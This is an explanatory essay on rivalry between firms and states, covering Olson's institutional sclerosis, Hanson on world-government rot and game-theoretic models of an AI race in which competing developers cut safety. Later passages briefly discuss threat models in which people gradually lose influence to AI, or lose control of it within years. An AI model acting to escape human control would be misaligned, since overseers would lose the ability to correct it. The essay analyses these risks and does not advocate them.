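# Competition between states and firms: does it keep institutions working or drive an unsafe AI race?

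## The two claims about rivalry and the terms they use

Firms compete for customers and investment, and states compete for territory, trade and influence. Economists, political scientists and historians have long argued about how this rivalry affects the competitors and everyone else. The argument matters more now because a handful of companies and two large states are openly competing to develop artificial intelligence, and many of the people developing it think it could be dangerous.

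The first claim in this debate is that organisations work well only while rivals can beat them. A firm that wastes money or protects its insiders loses customers to a firm that does not, and a state that clings to outdated rules loses trade, people or territory to a better-run neighbour. Without rivals, nothing forces out the waste, so it builds up. The economist Robin Hanson extends this worry to the whole planet in *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias. Rivalry can also bring about its own end. In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica (2013) modelled societies that evolve through conflict and found that one dominant power tends to emerge where outsiders have little influence.

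The other claim is that rivalry over a powerful and dangerous technology makes everyone less safe. Testing takes time, and a developer who takes that time may let a rival finish first. Each developer therefore tests less than it would if it were alone, even if all of them would prefer that everyone test more. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this idea into a mathematical model.

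The two claims are compatible. A town with three bakeries probably has better bread than a town with one, but its residents would be right to worry about three laboratories hurrying to be the first to grow a deadly virus. Both claims can even hold for a single company. Competition might keep an AI developer's prices low and its service reliable while also pushing it to release a model before it has finished the tests. The disagreement is about which conditions produce each effect and how far AI development meets those conditions.

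### The vocabulary

*Competitive pressure* is the loss of customers, investment, territory or influence that a firm or state expects if rivals outperform it. A café owner feels it when a second café opens across the street. Because the pressure comes from an expected loss, the owner may cut prices before any customer has left, even if the new café turns out to be a weak rival.

*Rent-seeking* means spending effort to win privileges or transfers instead of producing something of value. Taxi owners who persuade a city council to cap the number of licences earn more without carrying more passengers. This is also an example of *regulatory capture*, in which established firms use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The economist Mancur Olson thought that such behaviour spreads. Econlib illustrates his argument with steel producers who lobby for limits on imported steel. Everyone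 who uses steel then pays more, and other industries see the success and set up their own lobbies.

If this goes on long enough, the result is *institutional sclerosis*, the build-up of rules and protected interests that makes an organisation or state unable to adapt. An old tennis club can have the same problem on a small scale when no rule can be removed because each one suits some group of members. Prospect's *Good government* recounts that Olson used the term for stable democracies weighed down by their lobbies. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) lists some of the steps in the reasoning. The longer a society is stable within unchanged borders, the more lobbies it collects, and these lobbies decide more slowly than the people and firms that belong to them. Olson's account thus rests on lasting stability. This differs slightly from the claim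 that strong rivals prevent decay, since a country can be stable for a century and face tough foreign competitors throughout.

A *race* is a contest in which much of the reward goes to whoever reaches a goal first. For example, if two couples view the same flat and the landlord will take whoever signs first, the couple that stops to have the wiring checked may lose it.

In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of a lakeside community where dumping rubbish in the water is easier than taking it to the landfill. One more can of rubbish makes no noticeable difference, but the lake still ends up filthy. A *hazard externality* is the danger that one party's speed creates for others, which that party ignores because it falls on them. For example,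 a driver who speeds through a village gives some weight to the risk to himself but ignores the risk to pedestrians, which is the hazard externality.

In a *race to the bottom*, rivals lower their standards one after another because each fears losing to the others. For example, one delivery company drops its drivers' rest breaks so that it can promise faster delivery, and the rest follow. Among American lawyers, a standard example is Delaware. Companies in the United States can choose which state's corporate law applies to them, and many scholars, as Hutchison (2017) reports, have argued that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Other scholars dispute this. In a *race to the top*, one party's higher standard pushes rivals to match it, as when one carmaker offers a ten-year warranty and the others feel they must do the same. Despite the names, neither process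 has to be a race like the one between the two couples for the flat, since there may be no finish line and no prize for getting there first.

### Performing well and arriving first

Shops, hospitals and tax systems compete on how well they perform over time. A shop that closes for a month to replace its wiring loses about a twelfth of its yearly sales. A country that takes a year too long to reform its taxes loses some investment and can win it back later. But an inventor who takes extra care and files for a patent a month after a rival may get nothing for years of work, and a state whose rival develops a decisive weapon first may not get the chance to catch up.

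Many industries contain both kinds of rivalry. A drug company races for a patent and, after the patent expires, competes for years on price and supply. AI companies are in a continuing rivalry because they must win their subscribers again every month. People disagree about whether AI competition also has a finish line. The American government's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and compares the contest with China to the space race. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that competition in AI has no clear end, unlike the space race, which ended with a flag on the Moon.

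### Three games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Three of its simple models come up repeatedly in this debate. The most famous is the *prisoner's dilemma*, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide separately whether to confess. In the version below, two firms each decide whether to test a product fully or cut the tests short. Each cell lists firm A's payoff first and firm B's second, using invented numbers.

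| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A cuts tests** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If firm B tests fully, firm A gets 3 by testing fully and 5 by cutting. If firm B cuts, firm A gets 0 by testing and 1 by cutting. Firm A therefore does better by cutting whatever firm B does, and the same is true for firm B. Both firms cut and get 1 each, when each could have had 3. The same result follows from any payoffs where T > R > P > S. Here T (temptation) is the payoff for cutting alone, R (reward) for testing together, P (punishment) for cutting together, and S (sucker) for being the only one to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so the result does not require either firm to misjudge the other.

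One way out is for the two firms to meet repeatedly with no known end, since the threat of answering a cut in testing today with another tomorrow can be enough to keep both testing. Another is a *common rule*, a limit that binds all competitors at once, whether by law or by agreement. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that each player would give up its own freedom to defect if the others lost theirs too. People in a rivalry can overlook this option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo in which W. G. Nicholson recommended building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, but never mentioned that neither might build.

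A prisoner's dilemma can be good for people outside it. If the moves in the table are relabelled "keep the price high" and "undercut", it describes two bakers. Both would earn more if they kept prices high, but each has a reason to undercut the other, and their customers benefit. Competition law exists partly to stop the bakers from agreeing to keep prices high. The payoffs cover only the players, so they don't show whether the players' failure to cooperate is good or bad for everyone else.

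The *stag hunt* looks similar, but here cooperation breaks down because the players doubt each other. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a hunter gets 4 from a shared stag, 3 from a hare and 0 from waiting for the stag after the partner has gone. A hunter who is sure of the partner has nothing to gain by cheating, because 4 is more than 3. With these numbers, waiting for the stag makes sense only if the partner's chance of staying is above 75%. A hunter who puts that chance at 50% expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and leaves. Jervis adds that voicing such doubts makes matters worse, since the others then have more reason to leave. Believable assurance is enough to solve a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because there a player who is certain of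 the other's restraint still gains by defecting.

The *security dilemma* concerns states in particular, and it arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Unlike bars on a house window, a navy can be used to attack as well as defend. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a strong fleet of its own, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis argues that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Arbel and Tokson apply the idea to AI, arguing that each country's investment looks hostile to the other, whose response then seems to prove that the race was real all along.

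### Four features that separate the cases

These games leave out much of what distinguishes a bakery from a nuclear weapon. Four features account for most of the difference, and the first is who bears the harm. A restaurant owner bears the loss when the kitchen burns down, but the owner of a chemical plant may lose far less in an accident than the town downwind. The larger the share of the danger that falls on outsiders, the less they can rely on the owner's self-interest to protect them.

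Whether anyone can see safety before harm occurs also matters. Diners notice a dirty table but seldom see the kitchen, and most motorists cannot tell, even months later, whether a mechanic repaired the brakes properly. In such cases safety is a *hidden quality*, one that buyers cannot judge before or even after purchase. A careful mechanic has higher costs than a careless one and, without an inspector or a guarantee, no easy way to show customers what they are paying for.

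Rivalries differ in whether the parties can survive a failure and learn from it. Competition improves restaurants partly through closures, because other owners can see what the failed one did wrong. This works only if someone is left to learn from the failure. Falling behind is also a kind of failure, and Jervis considers the fear of what rivals would then do the strongest force behind the security dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions because it was an island, while Austria could not because it had strong powers on its borders. Americans later disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, while supporters thought catastrophe would be nearly certain in that case.

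The remaining feature is how much more the first to arrive gets than the second. The winner of a patent race gets nearly everything, while the first supermarket in a new suburb gets a few good months. Arbel and Tokson think the gap is small in AI because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. They grant that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, which they attribute to factories and manufacturing know-how that are hard to copy.

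The harder case for them is AI that improves itself, because a small lead might then grow into a large one. They doubt that the lead would grow fast enough to last. But they wrote in May 2026. That summer, employees of the leading companies said in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", reprinted by Jack Clark of Anthropic, that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, this fourth feature is where AI is hardest to judge from past technologies.

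### Who competes in AI, and for what

Only a few companies are *frontier developers*, which build the most capable AI models of their time. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top four in the United States. The business writer Igor Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, thinks only Anthropic and Google are still in real contention.

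Anthropic competes mainly for business customers. By Pejic's figures, it receives 55% of what companies spend on direct access to language models for their own software, and it had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $10 billion for OpenAI. It also competes for capital and raised $107 billion from its stock-market debut and a private placement. OpenAI built its business around consumers, among whom ChatGPT still leads, and its much larger losses leave it more dependent on investors' patience. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its own forecast, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Huxiu's *谷歌开始夺回主导权* (2026). Google wants to win AI customers through its cloud service, office software and phones while protecting its income from search advertising, which Huxiu puts at about $230 billion in 2025 and some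 of which AI search could take away. xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Meta are trying to break into the market but have little presence in it so far. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax compete largely on cost and on getting more out of limited computing power.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. In a market growing this fast, a company that makes no progress for half a year can expect to lose a great deal.

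The two main states in the contest are the United States and China. The AI Action Plan makes global dominance the American goal, on the grounds that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. China's government also wants economic and military strength from AI, and it wants to depend less on American chips. Each state's case for moving quickly rests partly on its companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, American developers and officials fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, where developers release strong models that anyone can download.

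More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier". They want the American government to back an international effort on *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from doing this alone. Axios and Martin both call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Martin explains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

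If the companies lack only the assurance that the others will slow down too, they are in a stag hunt. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a company would speed up even with that assurance. Inspection and trust might be enough in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma would probably require a common rule with penalties. The companies' statements are not enough to determine which game they are in, because a company in either one has good reason to say it would slow down if the others did.

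## The argument that rivalry keeps institutions working

The argument for leaving rivalry alone is that organisations gather privileges and rules as they age, and the people inside rarely remove them because each one benefits someone who will defend it. On this view, the prospect of losing to an outside rival pushes an organisation to reform, and if it doesn't, the rival replaces it. An organisation with no outside rivals therefore keeps decaying.

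Suppose a town's weavers' guild decides who may own a loom. Its members keep the number of looms low because scarce cloth sells at a high price. When weavers in the next town start selling cheaper cloth, the guild must either allow more looms or lose its customers. If the guild controlled every loom in the world, its customers would have nowhere else to go. The argument assumes that nothing else, such as an election or a king, could force the guild to allow more looms.

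### How privileges build up

The economist Gordon Tullock explained in a 1967 article that privileges cost a country more than they appear to, because firms spend money trying to get them. A firm that wants a valuable licence pays lobbyists, and so do the firms that fail to get it. Economists usually missed this cost because they treated a monopolist's extra profit as money that moved from customers to the firm, with little loss to the country as a whole. Tullock compared this with burglary, where the stolen goods still exist afterwards but the burglar has spent time and money on tools and the whole street has spent money on locks.

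Anne Krueger named this behaviour rent-seeking in 1974. She estimated that import licences in Turkey were worth about 15% of national product in 1968, and that several kinds of government-created privilege in India were worth about 7% of national income in 1964. The waste is that large only if competitors together spend as much as the privileges are worth. Whether rivalry helps depends on what the rivals are competing for, because rent-seeking is itself a contest, often a fierce one, and more rivals can mean more waste.

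Mancur Olson explained why privileges should build up over time. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007) traces his reasoning to his earlier work on why groups form. Everyone in a group gains from what it achieves, including those who contribute nothing, so each person would like the others to do the work. Small groups handle this better because members notice who isn't contributing. Large groups have to offer members something extra, such as cheap insurance, or punish people who stay out. Organizing takes years, so a long peace leaves a country with many lobbies, most of them serving narrow interests.

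Narrow lobbies prefer transfers to growth because transfers bring their members more money. Suppose a lobby's members earn 1% of the country's income. If they campaign for a reform that adds $1 billion to national income, they get about $10 million and pay for the whole campaign. If they campaign instead for a tariff that brings them $100 million and costs the country $1 billion, they bear about $10 million of the cost and come out $90 million ahead. A lobby whose members earned half the country's income would reject that tariff, because they would bear $500 million of the cost.

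Olson used this difference to explain why some countries grew faster than others in the decades after the Second World War. According to Greenspun's summary in *How Rich Countries Die* (2009), Germany and Japan grew quickly because military defeat had broken up their lobbies. The unions that formed afterwards were broad, so their members had a stake in the whole economy. Britain, which had gone longer than any other major nation without invasion, revolution or dictatorship, had a dense network of lobbies and grew more slowly than other large democracies.

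### What the statistical tests found

Three countries are too few to test a theory well, and Olson turned to the American states for more cases. Older states had more union members and grew more slowly, and states with more union members also grew more slowly. Olson counted the age of the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War, reasoning that Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. But those states were also poor, and poor regions often grow fast because they are catching up, which could produce the same pattern even if lobbies had no effect.

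Later researchers counted interest groups directly. Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007), in *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, used 169 observations from 86 countries at two points in time. They found that capital and productivity grew more slowly in countries with more interest groups. Coates and Heckelman (2003), in *Interest Groups and Investment*, studied 42 countries and found that interest groups harmed investment in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but had a different effect elsewhere.

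Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works and judged that they support Olson's theory "generally but certainly not universally". Some steps of the theory have more support than others. Only a handful of the studies tested whether stable societies accumulate lobbies. Many of the others compared years of stability with growth and paid little attention to the lobbies. Most also compared different countries instead of following one country as it aged, which makes it hard to rule out that other differences between old and young states explain the results.

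A count of lobbies also gives the same weight to a chamber of commerce that wants a new port and a cartel that wants to keep out imports. *Special interest groups, political parties, and economic growth in the United States*, a dissertation on the fifty states in the late 1980s, objects that business groups are the most numerous and powerful lobbies and mostly favour growth.

For the argument about rivalry, a larger gap is that these tests measure lobbies or years of stability, not how strong a country's foreign rivals were.

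### Slack, and the people who remove it

Harvey Leibenstein described how firms sheltered from competition can decay even without lobbies. In 1966 Leibenstein gave the name *X-inefficiency* to the gap between what a firm produces and what it could produce with the same workers and machines. People in a sheltered firm settle into a comfortable level of effort, and the firm earns enough to let them. One of Leibenstein's examples was two similar oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years, one had produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. Then new managers took over the less productive refinery, and its output began to rise quickly with the same workforce.

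Leibenstein thought competitive pressure was an important cure for slack, but the improvement at the Egyptian refinery came from new managers. Owners can dismiss managers and voters can dismiss governments, so the claim that insiders rarely remove privileges is too strong if it means they never do.

American transport is a good counterexample to the idea that reform needs a threatening rival. Until the 1970s, as Greenspun recounts, the federal government protected the profits of railways, trucking companies and airlines and kept newcomers out. The Ford administration then pushed for deregulation, and by 1980 Congress had removed most of the controls, though no foreign airline was threatening to take over domestic routes. Reformers could, however, point to airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which were outside federal control and charged much less for flights of similar length.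 The episode therefore supports a weaker claim, that reform is easier when someone nearby is doing things differently.

Some people who accept that rules accumulate propose remedies that work from the inside. In the Hoover Institution's *Regulations* (2026), Patrick McLaughlin argues that the American regulatory system tends to keep expanding by design. He wants Congress to approve the costliest rules, agencies to weigh costs against benefits rigorously, and a permanent office to continue reform from one administration to the next. A believer in rivalry would reply that this office will develop its own insiders. That may happen, and it is a reason to expect the remedy to weaken, but it does not show that only an outside rival can help.

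### Leaving and complaining

When outsiders do discipline an organisation, it is usually because people leave. Charles Tiebout applied this idea to local government in 1956. In his model, households choose a town much as shoppers choose a shop, and a town with high taxes and poor schools loses residents to its neighbours. The model assumes that people can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. It also assumes that what one town does has no effect on the others. If a town attracts factories by letting them pollute the river, people downstream cannot fix this by moving into the polluting town.

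Albert Hirschman was less confident that departures make institutions improve. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) separated *exit*, or leaving, from *voice*, or complaining and pressing for change. He began by asking why the Nigerian railways performed badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing customers put little pressure on managers. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways also lost their most persistent critics. Without lorries, those customers might have stayed and forced the railways to improve.

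Competition can leave a bad organisation in place if someone pays its bills. Exit, meaning people leaving for a rival, works only if the loss hurts the people in charge and enough of them have time to respond. Olson described one case that meets these conditions well. Open borders weaken a cartel of domestic producers because customers can buy abroad, and the producers' sales fall at once.

Germany and Japan developed new institutions after war had devastated them, not because fear of defeat led them to reform. Olson's theory doesn't imply that permanent danger is desirable either. As Heckelman explains, constant upheaval opens new routes for rent-seeking, and the theory predicts the best growth where a recent upheaval has removed the lobbies and people expect a long period of calm.

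### Hanson on a world without outsiders

In an Overcoming Bias essay on world government, Robin Hanson considers what would happen if threats from outside disappeared everywhere and permanently. His concern extends beyond a formal world state. He observes that experts and officials in different countries increasingly belong to one community and hesitate to depart from its consensus on medicine, finance or nuclear power. As the threat from outside weakens, politicians can spend more of their effort on internal fights and rent-seeking, and rulers can more easily suppress dissent and entrench themselves.

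Hanson's other worry is a slower process called *rot*, and the clearest example is software. Each new feature makes parts of a program depend on one another in ways nobody planned. The next change takes more work, so programmers make fewer changes. They can tidy the code for a while, but they almost always end up rewriting a large program from scratch. Hanson thinks legal systems behave similarly, with occasional tidying such as the emperor Justinian's simplification of Roman law. Older firms also tend to grow more slowly.

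Rivals do not stop any of this from happening inside a given organisation. An industry with many firms keeps innovating even as each one slows down, because new firms take over from old ones. Hanson later cited Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), who found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. This happened even though those states had neighbours who wanted their land. If Hanson is right, rivalry keeps institutions working mainly because new organisations replace old ones, and a world government would be dangerous because nothing could replace it.

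The argument's weak point is its reliance on analogies. Hanson acknowledges that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, so firms do not age quite as animals do. Hanson also leaves the main question open. Global governance might resemble a single ageing firm or an industry in which many arrangements compete, and a simple design with few dependencies might be enough to keep it healthy.

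In June 2026 Hanson returned to the subject in *Why Excess Regulation*, a post on Overcoming Bias. The post compares systems by their *adaption power*, the speed at which they find and adopt better alternatives. Markets have a lot of it, while governments and regulators have little. Hanson argues that if the two sides could influence each other equally, the faster system would tend to reshape the slower one. In practice regulators have great influence over firms, but societies treat firms' influence over regulators as corruption, so the slower system ends up steering the faster one.

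Hanson's explanation of excess regulation complicates the simple case for rivalry, because he thinks competition between states built the governments that regulate too much. In his account, war rewarded societies that could coordinate on a large scale, so it selected for empires that taxed and drafted their people and resisted interference. Rulers later merged local cultures into national ones to win support for their wars, and people who felt they belonged to one nation became keener to regulate one another.

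One reader replied to the post that markets also produce child labour and pollution, and that a regulator cannot curb them if firms can push it around. The reply has some force, because a regulator that adapts quickly to what firms want may simply be captured. Hanson would need to show that firms' influence would lead regulators to better rules, not just rules that suit those firms.

Hanson also doesn't think that better government would settle the matter. *Dangers of Competent Governance*, published on Overcoming Bias, considers *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal to have betting markets guide policy by forecasting its results. If futarchy worked well, societies would let governments control more of life and rely less on competition. Societies with bad goals would then reach them faster. Others might use futarchy to reverse their decline, and Hanson expects this variety to be useful in the long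 run, after a possibly painful transition.

### What rivalry selects for

Hanson calls a society "adaptive" in the biological sense if it survives and spreads, whether or not it is a good place to live. Guive Assadi bases an objection on this distinction in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

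The main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Competition had made societies better at taking and holding territory, but it had probably left the average member worse off.

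Assadi thinks only three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a society could safely ignore its rivals. Leaving aside human extinction, an evolutionary future is then at least as likely as the absence of all three. As an invented example, if the chance of no world government is 80%, the chance of no strong coordination in that case is 70%, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage given both is 80%, the minimum is about 45%.

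The defenders' best reply is that competitive success and people's welfare often go together. A state that wants to be strong needs productive workers, and people who can leave are hard to mistreat. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, made a version of this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Erdil's view, slavery ended largely because the Industrial Revolution made it inefficient. Russia, for example, freed its serfs in the 1860s even though Britain could not have forced it to.

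Patel was not convinced. Around a fifth of the people under Roman control may have been slaves, and a historian had told Patel that the maturity of the Roman economy made slavery on that scale possible. Patel also brought up factory farming, where economic incentives seem to have increased suffering. Erdil also thinks that farming societies suppressed people's wish for freedom because authoritarian rule worked better at the time. This makes Erdil's account less comforting than it first sounds, because if values follow efficiency, they will improve only while decent values are also efficient.

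*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could stop competition from keeping institutions responsive to people. Firms now need people as workers and customers, and states need them as taxpayers and soldiers, so people have influence even where they have no vote. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses to one that does not. A state that draws most of its revenue from AI has less reason to keep its citizens content. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. The argument assumes that AI replaces people almost everywhere, including in jobs that give them power. If it does, more rivalry makes people's loss of influence harder to avoid.

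Selection through competition also takes time. Assadi points out that technology now changes so quickly that practices suited to one period become useless before they can spread. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably slow their growth. If rivalry has failed to correct this over several decades, it may be a poor tool for correcting AI policy in a few years.

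Rivals can also punish only the failures that someone notices. A town that stops repairing its water pipes can offer lower taxes and attract residents for twenty years. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* raises the concern that AI companies could compete by profiling and manipulating people more effectively. More competition would then make privacy worse unless the law first changed what companies gain from surveillance.

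Removing rivals could still be dangerous. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of a totalitarian world state, which could stagnate without falling behind anyone and whose rulers would have no outside society to compare themselves with. Assadi also distinguishes competition set up for a purpose, such as firms competing for customers under a legal system, from competition that nobody controls. A society could keep the first kind while limiting the second, and most defenders of markets already want laws against fraud and theft.

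### Who applies the argument to AI

People who apply these ideas to AI have different rivals in mind. Writers at the Civitas Institute are concerned about the small number of frontier developers. They warn that a market without enough dynamism puts "insufficient pressure on companies to align their products with consumer preferences" and with society's wider interests. They cite Western Union, which bought up its young competitors in the telegraph business. They also warn that regulators may hesitate to be strict with a company when the country has few others to turn to.

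Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* treats AI itself as the outsider. It predicts that tax professionals will lobby for a law that makes AI-prepared returns invalid until a certified human has reviewed them, and will defend it on grounds of privacy and liability. This argument applies Olson's theory to professional licences. It is persuasive about motives, but those motives don't show whether human review catches enough errors to be worth the cost.

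The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slow governments will "fragment or recede to a few core competencies" as AI changes the cost of running institutions. In Hanson's terms this would be replacement, though it is not obvious that whatever took their place would govern better.

Besiroglu came closest to the argument about rival states in the 2025 interview. Patel had asked what would happen if the United States disliked another country's AI-driven growth and cut off trade with it. Besiroglu agreed that this was plausible, but added that visible success would also give other countries a reason to copy how the successful country was governed. Erdil compared this with the Industrial Revolution, when Britain and the Netherlands led and countries with worse institutions had to catch up. In this account, the pressure to improve comes from another country's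 success, and a country that falls behind survives to imitate it. The interview's separate discussion of an arms race was about whether a one-year lead would be enough to win a war. Erdil doubted it, because even decades-old missiles might deter an attacker.

Erdil also said, while discussing the distant future, that limiting competition was probably a bad idea, although societies might want to build the capacity to do so in case they learned otherwise. Patel similarly argued that when nobody knows how AI will develop, it is better to leave decisions spread among many people than to make a dramatic central move such as nationalising the AI companies. This is a serious argument for variety, but it works best when decision-makers who make mistakes mainly harm themselves.

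By November 27, 2026, Erdil had moved to Google DeepMind and the emphasis was different. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project agreed on the need to stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Kokotajlo expects humans to lose control of AI within a few years unless the companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel traces their main disagreement to timing. Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

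## Models in which competing developers cut safety

Economists and philosophers have built formal models to examine the worry that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. The developers in these models understand the danger and would rather avoid it, so if they cut safety, it is because of their rivals. The models can show what has to be true for rivalry to make developers careless, and how much each condition matters, but they can't establish how real companies behave.

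### A race scored on capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. For example, a team with a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.8. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.9.

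The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.3, there is a 70% chance of a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Building a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that does it. How much a team values a rival's success depends on *enmity*, written e. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 0.4, a rival's success is worth 0.6, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

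Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, teams tend to differ so much in capability that cutting safety seldom changes who wins, but when µ is small, the winner may be the team that took the most risk.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this was close to the situation in AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew their budgets but not how hard the problem was. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, so that each wins with a chance of 1/n. One team then considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, ε:

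- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ.
- It might have won anyway, with a chance of 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams cut safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss. This gives a safety level of s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more.

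With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but with a continuous range of safety levels instead of two options. Halving the enmity would bring both teams to full safety, while adding three teams at the original enmity would raise the chance of disaster to 80%.

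Information changes these results in a way that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability can discover that it is weak. It then has little to lose by taking risks, because it probably won't win a careful race. With µ = 2, a team with a capability of 0.4 would choose a safety level of just 0.2, whereas it would have chosen full safety if it hadn't known it was weak.

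When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the second team has 1.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) is 1.0, and the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.2. At an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing from losing, so it will do this. The leader can only prevent it by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, where the second team cannot beat it even with no precautions, but the chance of disaster is then 70%. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6, because the second team would get as much from letting the leader win as from beating it recklessly. Two teams that knew they were exactly equal would take no precautions.

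Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace much of this result to an extreme assumption in the original model, that the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. Two teams that discover they are close so have a strong incentive to cut safety. When Emery and colleagues add luck to the model, cutting safety improves a team's chances less, and teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard. Once luck matters enough, making capabilities public is often safer than letting each team know only its own. The finding that knowledge of capabilities is dangerous therefore applies mainly to races that small leads decide.

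The original model supports building trust between teams, merging them and favouring technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. Merging usually reduces the danger, but when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, having more teams can reduce it instead, because the best team is less likely to be a weak one.

### Firms that divide fixed resources

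*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm must split limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of getting there first, while spending on safety delays arrival but lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. In Armstrong's model, choosing safety also slows a team down, but the team has no budget to divide.

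In these models, dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Suppose an industry has 100 units of computing power. If one firm owns all of it, a unit spent on speed only brings AGI forward. If five firms own 20 units each, a unit spent on speed also raises its owner's chance of beating the other four, so each firm has a reason to spend on speed that the single firm did not have. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous, even though the industry still has only 100 units.

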